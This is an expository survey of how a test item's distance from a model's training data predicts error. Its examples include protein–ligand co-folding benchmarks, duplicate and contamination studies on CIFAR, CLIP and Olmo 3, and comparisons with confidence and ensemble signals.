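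Average scores are hard to compare between models with different training cutoffs. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 67.8% for a version of the model Pearl on 196 recent complexes, compared with 53.5% for AlphaFold 3. But this version of Pearl was trained on structures released up to December 2023, over two years after AlphaFold 3's cutoff, so some of the test complexes may be closer to Pearl's training data than to AlphaFold 3's.

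Boltz-2 has a later training cutoff than Boltz-1, and its training data included over 25,000 more archive entries, which moved many test complexes into higher similarity bins. Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement over Boltz-1 within each bin, however. If success in each bin stays the same while complexes move to higher bins, overall success rises, as one would expect if closer training examples helped. This is only weak evidence about the cause, because the two models also differ in other ways.

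### Are unfamiliar complexes harder in themselves?

Unfamiliar complexes, like the night photographs in the first section, may be harder for any method, even one trained on many similar examples. To help test this, researchers run the same complexes through a control method that cannot benefit from nearby training examples. If that method also does worse on the unfamiliar complexes, they are probably harder in themselves.

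Škrinjar and colleagues used docking, in which a program searches for a pose that fits a given protein structure according to a fixed scoring formula. Given the true protein structure and the location of the pocket, docking did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the novel complexes were no harder by this standard.

The control covers only part of the task, because the co-folding models also have to predict the protein's structure. When the docking program used AlphaFold 3's predicted structure instead of the true one, its success again depended on similarity to the training data. AlphaFold 3 usually found the right pocket and got its overall shape right, but small errors in that shape can stop a ligand from fitting.

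Another baseline copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex and adjusted it to remove clashes. For complexes highly similar to the training data, its success rate was close to AlphaFold 3's, especially when success depended only on the ligand's position. This resembles Cohen and colleagues' finding that the labels an image network assigns nearly match those chosen by a vote among the nearest training images. However, the pose baseline had an advantage because it used the true pose to choose the training complex.

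*Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* applied a similar control to peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Co-folding models did much worse on complexes chosen to differ from the training data than on a standard test set, while the docking program HADDOCK did better. Part of HADDOCK's improvement probably came from an easier task, because it did not have to account for the protein changing shape when the peptide binds.

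Similarity to the closest training complex does not reflect all the relevant training data. Models did better than expected on unfamiliar complexes whose ligands resembled molecules found in more than 100 training structures, such as the building blocks of proteins and DNA. Complexes with these ligands account for most of the successes at low similarity. A model may have learned how such ligands bind from many different pockets, none of which is close to the new one.

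High similarity doesn't guarantee success either. In one complex, all four models predicted the mirror image of part of the ligand, possibly copying a similar group in the closest training complex. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) cites studies in which models kept a memorised pose even after researchers mutated the pocket in ways that should disrupt binding. These cases resemble activity cliffs.

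### Family support and affinity

Family support requires only the protein's sequence, unlike the pose-and-pocket measure. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) defines it as the number of structures in PDBbind whose proteins belong to the same family as the test protein. PDBbind is a collection of complexes with measured affinities, and the paper forms families by grouping proteins with at least 30% sequence identity. The count includes the test complex, so a family support of 1 means that PDBbind has no other structure from that family.

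The benchmark has 18,759 complexes published up to 2019. The main model, Nesso-1, predicts binding affinity. Valence Labs (2026) developed it on the view that a separate affinity predictor may not need an all-atom structure. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues measured accuracy as the linear correlation between predicted and measured affinity.

Like R², a correlation depends on the spread of the true values, and large families tend to have a wider range of affinities. The comparison therefore included only complexes with affinities between 4.5 and 8 on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten.

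The control was a random forest trained on ligand fingerprints and the amino-acid composition of the proteins. Five-fold cross-validation kept each family within one fold, so the forest was never tested on a family used to train it.

| Family support | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | −0.030 | 0.259 |
| 2–5 | 0.225 | −0.007 | 0.264 |
| 6–20 | 0.378 | −0.008 | 0.257 |
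| 21–80 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.254 |
| 81–300 | 0.437 | 0.371 | 0.196 |
| 301 or more | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.177 |

Nesso-1's correlation is 0.446 higher in the bottom row than in the top row, while the forest's is 0.082 lower. These changes differ by 0.528, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.75. Boltz-2's correlation rises similarly, but its figures are much less certain because Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran out of computing power after 583 complexes.

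The group with the highest support contains only seven families, but leaving out any one of them changed Nesso-1's gap by at most 0.015. The gap also remained among proteins whose exact sequence appeared only once in the collection, so it does not come just from the same protein appearing with other ligands.

They also estimated how Nesso-1's error on each complex changed with family support, after adjusting for ligand similarity, protein length, publication year and other factors. Each tenfold increase in support was associated with an average error 0.13 units smaller. Going from 1 structure to 100 would reduce the average error by 0.26 units, or a factor of 1.8 in binding strength. This average difference doesn't show how well family support ranks individual complexes by error.

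The forest's flat results make it less likely that affinities are generally easier to predict in large families. But the forest does not use three-dimensional structure. If large families tend to have rigid, well-defined pockets, a model that uses structure could predict their affinities more accurately even if the forest could not. The docking program smina does use structure, and its accuracy did not clearly improve with support. However, its overall correlation with affinity was only 0.095, so its accuracy had little room to fall where support was low.

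### How an average hides the unfamiliar families

Across all affinities and families, Nesso-1 had a correlation of 0.588, compared with 0.479 for the forest. For families with at most five structures, the forest had the higher correlation, 0.411 compared with 0.324 for Nesso-1. The forest had the advantage of being trained on other complexes from the same collection.

A model can get a good average score just by identifying the protein's family. When Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues split the complexes at random, using the average affinity of each protein's family as the prediction gave a correlation of 0.564, almost as high as Nesso-1's. This baseline does not use the ligand, so it cannot predict which of two molecules binds a protein more tightly.

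With a random split, a forest that used both protein and ligand had a correlation of 0.740, compared with 0.676 for one that used only the ligand. With whole protein families held out, the correlations were 0.456 and 0.503, respectively. Information about the protein thus improved predictions for familiar families but made them worse for new ones, probably because the forest had learned to associate particular kinds of protein with particular affinities.

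### No matching gradient for ligands

Ligand similarity had no detectable effect on Nesso-1's error once Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues accounted for family support. They measured similarity as the fingerprint overlap between each ligand and its closest match in the rest of the collection. If Nesso-1 relied mainly on similar ligands from its training data, its accuracy should also have risen with this overlap.

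In families with at most five structures, Nesso-1 was more accurate for unfamiliar ligands than for familiar ones; its correlation was 0.26 higher. The confidence interval for this difference, 0.01 to 0.50, only just excludes zero, so the difference may be due to chance. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues suggest that the familiar ligands often belong to series of closely related molecules, which are hard to rank against each other.

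The similarity measure may also explain the lack of a gradient. The closest ligand in the collection may have been tested on a different protein, and its affinity for that protein may be little help in predicting the affinity of the new complex. The result rules out a strong effect of similarity as measured here, but unfamiliar chemistry could still affect error in ways this measure doesn't capture.

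*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, a study of a single protein, reports that co-folding can accurately predict poses for ligands unlike those in the training data. Three models placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its true position in 90% to 92% of 489 complexes, compared with 80% for a docking program. But this criterion only tests whether the ligand is in the right area, not whether its pose is right.

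In Runs N' Poses, by contrast, models often failed on unfamiliar poses in familiar pockets. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because Runs N' Poses measures similarity between poses and tests pose prediction, while the other measures similarity between fingerprints and tests affinity prediction. Two ligands with similar fingerprints can bind in different ways.

### Adding evolutionary data

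Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also tested pose prediction on 50 proteins with a family support of 1 and 50 from families with at least 301 structures. They ran Boltz-2 twice on each, once with only the protein's own sequence and once with an alignment of related sequences from large databases. The alignment gives clues about structure because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution.

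| Method | Protein information supplied | Success, support of 1 | Success, support of 301 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2 | Own sequence | 2% | 66% |
| Boltz-2 | Own and related sequences | 46% | 66% |
| smina | True structure | 62% | 86% |
| SigmaDock | True structure | 52% | 80% |
| DiffDock-L | True structure | 18% | 54% |

When given alignments of related sequences, Boltz-2 succeeded on 22 of the 49 novel proteins it had previously failed on, and it still succeeded on all the novel proteins it had predicted successfully before. On familiar families, it succeeded on three proteins it had previously failed on and failed on three it had previously predicted successfully. The alignments supplied information that Boltz-2 had lacked about the proteins whose failures they fixed. Low support alone cannot account for those failures, because the model's weights, the test proteins and their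 family support were the same in both runs.

One explanation is that Boltz-2 had learned the structures of well-studied families during training and didn't need the alignments for them. A protein can also have few similar known structures but many related known sequences. Such a protein would not be in a sparse region if distance were measured by sequence. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues have not yet tested whether predictions improved most for the proteins with the largest number of related sequences.

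The 64-point gap without alignments exaggerates the problem in ordinary use, because Boltz-2 normally receives alignments, and the gap with them is 20 points. The experiment also changed the model's input, not its training data, so it doesn't test whether adding structures from a novel family would reduce the error.

Chai-1's results were less clear. With alignments, its success rate rose from 22% to 33% on novel families but fell from 58% to 46% on familiar ones. Many of its runs failed to produce a pose, so this comparison covers only 69 of the 100 proteins.

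### Difficulty and exposure

Some of the difficulty of the novel proteins in this test was unrelated to their novelty. The docking program smina uses a formula that stays fixed during the experiment, yet its success rate fell from 86% on familiar families to 62% on novel ones. With 50 proteins in each group, this 24-point drop has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the extra difficulty could be slight or large.

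SigmaDock and DiffDock-L are neural networks that, like smina, received the true protein structure. SigmaDock's drop of 28 points is only slightly larger than smina's, so difficulty could explain nearly all of it. DiffDock-L's drop is larger, at 36 points. Subtracting smina's drop from Boltz-2's would not be valid, because Boltz-2 also has to predict the protein's structure.

In Runs N' Poses, docking with the true structure did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. The two studies sort complexes by different measures, and Škrinjar and colleagues scored docking by the best of up to 25 poses. Researchers therefore have to check separately for each measure and test set whether unfamiliar complexes are harder.

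Family support is also a proxy for a model's training data. Valence Labs has not disclosed Nesso-1's training cutoffs. A family may have many structures because its proteins crystallise easily or because drug companies have studied them for decades, and either could make predictions easier even if the model had not learned from those structures.

The models may have been trained on the test complexes, all of which were public by 2019, before Boltz-2's structural cutoff of June 2023. If a test complex was in the training set, its nearest-neighbour distance is zero, however small its family is. Family support would then work more like a density score. The results would show that one training example is often not enough, but they would not measure test error in the strict sense.

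To reduce this problem, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues used 643 compounds tested against an enzyme from a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. The measurements became public in May 2026, and only two structures from the enzyme's family had been available before the models' known cutoffs. The rank correlation with measured affinity was 0.486 for Nesso-1's predictions, 0.395 for Boltz-2's, and 0.469 for a ranking by molecular weight. These results fit the weak performance on poorly supported families, but one protein is not enough to show how accuracy changes with support.

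## Evidence from image and language models trained on very large datasets

Computing an input's distance from the training data requires access to that data, but the developers of many leading language models keep their training sets secret, as Valence Labs did with Nesso-1's training cutoffs. Even public training sets can be too large to search in full. LAION-400M, which is often used to train image models, has about 400 million captioned images, 8,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set.

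Training sets gathered from the web also tend to contain copies of test items, which a model may get right by recalling them. Error can then seem to rise with distance even if it differs only between items with copies and items without. Suppose a tenth of the test items have copies in the training data, and the model gets 3% of these wrong and 28% of the others, however far away they are. Distance then has an AUROC for errors of 0.56, although it does not predict errors among the nine tenths of items without copies. If distance had an effect beyond recall, error would rise gradually with distance among those items.

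### How researchers search large training sets

For text, the simplest search is for shared wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and some developers remove training documents that share a 13-gram with a test question. The search is fast, but it can miss a copy of the question in which one word has changed. A 25-word question contains 13 different 13-grams, all of which include the 13th word, so replacing that word leaves no match.

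*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes the ∞-gram model, an n-gram model without a fixed length. To predict the next word, it finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that occurs in the training data and checks which words followed it there. If a language model's predictions have a high rank correlation with the ∞-gram model's predictions, the language model is probably following the wording of its training data closely. This method also depends on exact matches, so it misses paraphrases.

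Pixel distance finds exact copies of an image but can miss shifted or recoloured ones. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) therefore combined it with two measures of visual similarity to find copies of CIFAR test images in the 80 million pictures from which CIFAR was drawn. It removed 24,000 copies of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images. A looser definition of a near-duplicate would have given nearly 14 million.

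Embedding search can find paraphrases of a test item by returning the training items at the smallest cosine distance from it in a network's learned features. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the pretraining data, the much larger body of text used first. Processing these 260 gigabytes took about two days on eight high-end chips.

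The researchers looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach a model how to solve a test item even if the wording is different. Another language model judged whether each close match was a semantic duplicate. The standard filters missed most of the duplicates the researchers found. Five filters combined, including 13-gram matching, would have removed 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the same five filters plus two designed for code would have removed 0.6%.

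Embedding search has the opposite weakness, as it returns many items that share only a topic with the query. The closest match was a semantic duplicate for 28% of the CodeForces problems, although 76% had at least one duplicate among their closest 100 matches. An input's nearest-neighbour distance may therefore be the distance to an irrelevant training item, while a useful one lies farther away.

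The 76% is less certain than the 28%. The researchers took up to 100 matches from each of five training datasets, so each problem had up to 500 chances of a false match. If the judge wrongly accepted only 0.3% of the matches, 78% of the problems would have at least one false duplicate. The result for MBPP is more certain, because the judge accepted about 40% of the matches it checked, far more than its error rate could explain.

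### Duplicates in CIFAR

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, measured how much test images that duplicate training images affect accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each test image, they found the nearest training image, using features learned by a small network to measure distance. One person then inspected the pairs in order of distance, stopping after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. Pairs counted as duplicates if the images were identical, came from the same photograph, or were so similar that the difference was hard to spot.

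By this standard, 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. A ResNet-110 network got none of the CIFAR-10 duplicates wrong, compared with 5.3% of the full test set. On CIFAR-100 it got 2.9% of the duplicates wrong, compared with 26.1% of the full test set.

Recall would explain this pattern, but the duplicated images may also be easier. For example, a picture that appears several times on the web may be a clear product photograph. Distinguishing between these explanations would require retraining the network without the copies.

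Barz and Denzler changed the test set instead, replacing the duplicates with new images from the same source. The error rates of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking barely changed, so the duplicates had lowered all their error rates by similar amounts. In the abstract, Barz and Denzler describe the effect as a 9% to 14% drop in accuracy, but these figures are relative increases in the error rate.

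Even the small increase on CIFAR-10 overstates the effect of the copies. ResNet-110 made 526 errors on the original test images, none on the 286 duplicates. Removing the duplicates without replacing them would have raised its error rate from 5.3% to 5.4%. With the replacements, the rate rose to 5.8%, 51 more errors than on the original test set. The 325 replacement images, which include 39 for duplicates within the test set, must therefore have an error rate of at least 16%, about three times that of the other images. This may be because the selection process rejected new images that closely resembled existing ones, which would tend to leave images farther from the training data.

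*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes an image model trained on about 300 million pictures. Removing near-duplicates of its training images from the test sets barely changed the results.

### Retraining CLIP without the closest images

CLIP is a model that learns to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. It does unusually well on drawings and other images unlike ordinary photographs, but its web training data contain many such images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether the most similar training images explain this success.

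CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of about 51,000 sketches, was 35% for sketches with no similar training image and up to 69% for sketches with a near-copy in the training data. The measure of similarity was the cosine similarity between images' features in another CLIP model. As with CIFAR, the difference might arise simply because frequently copied sketches are easier to recognise.

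To separate the two explanations, they removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They used ImageNet's training photographs to decide which images to remove. If the ImageNet photograph closest to a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. They repeated this for every sketch and kept the ImageNet photographs in the training set, so each sketch had the same nearest-neighbour distance to the reduced training set as to ImageNet alone.

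They did the same for five other test sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. The original training set had 201 million images. The table gives CLIP's accuracy after each removal.

| Images removed | Number removed | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
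| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Closest to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on the sketches fell by 5.4 percentage points when CLIP was retrained without the training images closest to them. The test sketches were the same before and after, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop, which makes removal and retraining stronger evidence than a correlation. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so the smaller training set had not made CLIP worse in general. Random variation between training runs is also unlikely to explain the drop, because accuracy on the sketches stayed between 49.6% and 50.5% in the four runs in which fewer than 400,000 images each were removed.

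Recall of near-copies can explain at most 3.1 points of the drop in accuracy, because only 3.1% of the sketches had a near-copy in LAION-400M. The rest of the drop probably comes from losing training images that were similar to the sketches but not near-copies.

But CLIP kept most of its accuracy. The retrained CLIP classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, whereas a model trained only on ImageNet would be expected to classify about 14% correctly if it had the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. Nearest-neighbour distance cannot explain this gap, because the experiment made that distance equal for the two training sets. A density score might explain it, since the reduced LAION set had 8.9 million images just beyond the cutoff for removal, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

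In a separate experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from a LAION set of 200 million. Removing the images closest to the test images lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones. Removing the 100 million farthest images had almost no effect. Removing the closest images sometimes improved accuracy on two unrelated test sets, MNIST's handwritten digits and SVHN's house numbers, so the closest images were not simply of higher quality.

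### Removing a whole style

The training set still contained many drawings after the closest images were removed. For a test sketch of a dog, the closest dog sketches were gone, but sketches of cats remained. CLIP may have learned what sketches look like from these and what dogs look like from photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed all drawings, paintings and similar renditions from the training set.

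They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions. Using the classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's reduced training set, around 11 million images, were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on other sets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

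| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as those trained on random LAION images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. CLIP's ability to recognise drawings therefore depends much more on seeing drawings in general than on seeing the ones closest to the test image.

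CLIP still learned something about drawings from photographs. When the researchers started with more natural images, they needed to add far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The distance from a test image to its nearest training image would not reflect this kind of learning, in which thousands of moderately similar examples each contribute a little.

### Nearest training examples in language tasks

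In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) studied eleven language datasets, eight of them classification tasks. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on each task and used general-purpose sentence embeddings to measure how similar each test item was to its five nearest training examples.

They then split the classification items by whether the correct label matched the nearest training example's label. The table compares accuracy on the 30% of items farthest from the training data with accuracy on the closest 30%.

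| Dataset and task | Same label, farthest | Same label, closest | Different label, farthest | Different label, closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, filling in a missing word | 73.5% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| ANLI, whether one text implies another | 63.5% | 67.2% | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| MNLI, the same task with easier items | 92.5% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 86.4% |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same | 90.5% | 92.8% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
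| TweetEval, whether a tweet is positive | 96.3% | 98.1% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| SST-2, whether a review sentence is positive | 97.6% | 99.5% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| AG News, the topic of an article | 98.2% | 98.5% | 73.2% | 65.5% |
| IMDb, whether a film review is positive | 95.7% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

Accuracy was higher on the test items closest to the training data in all eight datasets when their labels matched those of their nearest training items, but lower in five of the datasets when the labels differed. A close neighbour with a different label can apparently mislead a model, as with activity cliffs in chemistry. Measuring distance without comparing labels mixes these two effects.

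A new input can't be sorted this way because its correct label is unknown, but a user can compare the neighbour's label with the model's prediction, as the trust score does. Some of the errors on items whose label differs from their neighbour's may also be faults in the data. Kambhatla and colleagues inspected 100 such items, and in most, the label of the test item or its neighbour was ambiguous or wrong.

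With the sentence embeddings, copying the label of the nearest example was right for 90% of the AG News items but only 46% of the MNLI items, because two sentence pairs about the same subject can have different logical relations. With RoBERTa's own features after training on the task, copying was right for 89% of the MNLI items, almost as often as RoBERTa itself. This resembles Cohen and colleagues' result for images.

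The study measured distance only from the examples used to train RoBERTa for each task. RoBERTa had already learned from a much larger body of text, which could contain closer neighbours.

### Chain-of-thought on unfamiliar problems

Researchers can control all of a model's training data by training it from scratch on artificial problems. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

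Their problems use strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCYR into CCYRN. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

The table shows how models did as the test problems became less like the training problems. Edit distance measures how much of the model's output one would have to change to make it correct.

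| Test problems | Whole solution correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations of operations as in training | 100% | 0 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Combination that includes an unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% | 0.30 |

The share of correct solutions can drop abruptly while the quality of the output declines gradually.

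Changing the length of the strings had a similar effect. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter problems right, and their outputs were further off for two and six letters. Zhao and colleagues also tested changes in format by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the question. Performance fell steadily as they changed more of it. Some of this decline would occur with any method, because deleting a letter from the string removes information needed for the answer.

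Measured error on unfamiliar problems can also depend on whether one checks the final answer or the intermediate steps. Models trained to change letters first and then move them were tested with the order reversed. They got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong, because they still followed the familiar order and the result of these two operations is the same in either order. When a third operation made the order matter, all the answers were wrong.

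Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data,

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how different the training and test distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. New combinations of operations never occur in training, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. But the error can never exceed B, so the theorem places no real limit on it. It is compatible with perfect performance on the new combinations as well as with complete failure.

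A common objection is that the models were small. Those trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading models in 2026. Zhao and colleagues partly answered this by further training two existing models, LLaMA3-8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-14B (14 billion), on their problems. Both showed similar declines.

The narrow training may be a more serious limitation than size. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn each operation as a separate, reusable step. When about one in 6,700 training examples showed the new combination, models learned it quickly. This supports the claim that missing training data caused the failures, but it also shows that very little data was missing. Leading models train on far more varied problems, so they may not show the same sudden collapse.

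### Similar problems in the training data of current models

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much similar problems help a language model trained on ordinary text. They trained Olmo 3 further on copies or semantic duplicates of half the items in a test, then measured its accuracy on both halves. One such test, MuSR, asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. If the model merely recalled items, its accuracy would improve only on the half it had seen.

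| Added training items | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | – | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Closest items that are not duplicates | – | 68.6% | – | 48.8% |

Training on exact copies of MBPP exercises mainly improved results on the half the model had seen, as would be expected from recall. On MuSR, the seen and unseen halves improved equally, so the gain must come from something the items share, such as their structure or the reasoning they require. The added items also included solutions worked out by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and these may have taught Olmo 3 a better method.

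The MuSR gains did not extend to another set of mystery stories. Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on that set, so the stories might have been too hard to show any improvement. Semantic duplicates of MBPP improved accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. In a third test, on logic puzzles, most kinds of semantic duplicate hardly helped, and one lowered accuracy.

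The last row of the table is only weak evidence that training items similar to a test item are useless unless they duplicate it. For MuSR, even the closest training items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and did not resemble its problems.

A further experiment included four semantic duplicates of each seen MuSR item in 10,000 training examples, which the researchers considered a realistic amount of contamination. In three models, accuracy on the unseen half was 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates. The rate of four in 10,000 comes from MBPP. If every training item matched only one of the roughly 420 MBPP exercises, duplicates would make up 17% of the training data. That is implausible, so many items must match several exercises at once. In the experiment, duplicates of 125 different MuSR items made up 5% of the training data, which is probably more than in practice.

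### Matching the vocabulary of a test

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured the distance between a whole test and a whole training set, using only how often each word occurs:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share in the training data. Suppose a test uses two words equally often. If each makes up an eighth of the training data, the cross-entropy is 3 bits. If one makes up an eighth and the other only a thirty-second, it is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 bits, so this training data matches the test less well.

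The researchers trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of web text. On all ten tests, collections with a lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy. The collections also differed in quality and subject, so the result is only a correlation.

They then selected documents within a single collection to match the vocabulary of seven tests, and trained new models on the same amount of text each time. Average accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. Like the CLIP experiments, this experiment changes the training data while keeping the test items fixed, so it is good evidence that a closer match causes higher accuracy. But it measures only one distance for each whole test, which can't be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

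### Exact copies that models do not recall

A model may be unable to reproduce a passage from its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave Olmo 3 the beginnings of passages from its training data and measured how often it continued them correctly. The model did so in 0.2% of attempts for passages that occurred once, 0.9% for those that occurred two to nine times and 2.8% for those that occurred at least ten times. A count of copies distinguishes these groups, but nearest-neighbour distance does not, because it is zero for every passage.

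When the training data are secret, researchers can look for signs of recall by changing the questions. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how this works for mathematics problems. A model that works the problem out should still answer correctly after a small edit that changes the right answer or an edit that changes only the wording. A model that relies on recall will tend to give the old answer after the first kind of edit and may fail after the second.

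The second test can be hard to interpret. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased the sentences in WinoGrande and found that accuracy almost always fell. Memorised items did not seem to explain the whole drop, and a different method of scoring the answers may have contributed.

### Success without close examples

Olmo 3 answered 66% of the MuSR questions correctly before any extra training, although Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing like them in the data they searched. This suggests that a language model can succeed without close examples, but the questions are multiple-choice, so some correct answers would come from guessing. The search also covered only 1% of the pretraining data, so the rest may contain similar examples.

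This uncertainty is greater for the strongest models of 2026, because outsiders cannot search their training data. When one of these models solves a problem that looks new, outsiders cannot measure how far the problem was from that data.

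## Distance compared with other predictors of error

A model's outputs often contain signs of a likely mistake, which users can look for without access to the training data. Even users who have the data may prefer these signs, because searching for neighbours takes extra storage and computing time. Measuring distance is worth the extra resources only if it helps find errors that the outputs do not reveal.

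### Signals from the model's own outputs

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, usually with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for example, become about 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest probability, usually called the model's confidence, requires no extra computation because the network produces it with every prediction. Confidence is low near a boundary between classes, where the top two scores are close, but it can be high far from the training data. Distance can flag these far inputs even when confidence is high. If the last layer only multiplies the features by weights, doubling the feature vector doubles every score, so the scores in the example become 6, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises to 98%.

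Disagreement among several models is a more expensive signal. Developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and compare the predictions of this ensemble. Suppose one model gives a cat a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, the same as for two models that both answer 50%. Entropy separates the two cases:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

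The left side is 1 bit in both cases. The disagreement is 0.53 bits for the first pair of models and 0 for the second pair, whose predictions both indicate that the picture is ambiguous.

Unlike distance, disagreement between models reflects how much data they were trained on. If the spring experiment were repeated many times, the predictions for 9 kg would have a standard deviation of 3.9 mm with five measurements per experiment but only 0.4 mm with 500, even though the distance from the data would be about the same. But disagreement does not reveal errors that all the models share. For example, several networks trained on cars on dry roads, with the same penalty on large weights, would all fail to account for the ice.

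For generative models, a third signal is agreement among repeated samples. A language model that picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities can give different answers when asked the same question ten times. A user may put more trust in an answer that appears nine times than in one that appears three times. This takes ten times the computing of a single answer but needs only one trained model. It fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

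### Foreign inputs and wrong predictions

A score that detects foreign inputs well may detect errors poorly. Suppose a network that labels pictures as cats or dogs was trained only on photographs, so drawings are foreign to it. The table lists ten invented test pictures in order of distance.

| Picture | Kind | Distance | Confidence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | photograph | 1 | 99% | right |
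| B | photograph | 2 | 55% | wrong |
| C | photograph | 3 | 97% | right |
| D | photograph | 4 | 68% | right |
| E | photograph | 5 | 61% | wrong |
| F | drawing | 6 | 95% | right |
| G | photograph | 7 | 96% | right |
| H | drawing | 8 | 93% | right |
| I | drawing | 9 | 85% | right |
| J | drawing | 10 | 72% | wrong |

Distance detects the drawings very well. Drawing F is farther from the training data than five of the six photographs, and the other three drawings are farther than all six, so distance ranks 23 of 24 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.96. It is near chance at detecting errors. Of the three mislabelled pictures, B is farther away than one of the seven correctly labelled pictures, E than three and J than all seven, so distance ranks 11 of 21 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.52. Low confidence detects errors very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but is at chance for drawings, with an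 AUROC of 0.50.

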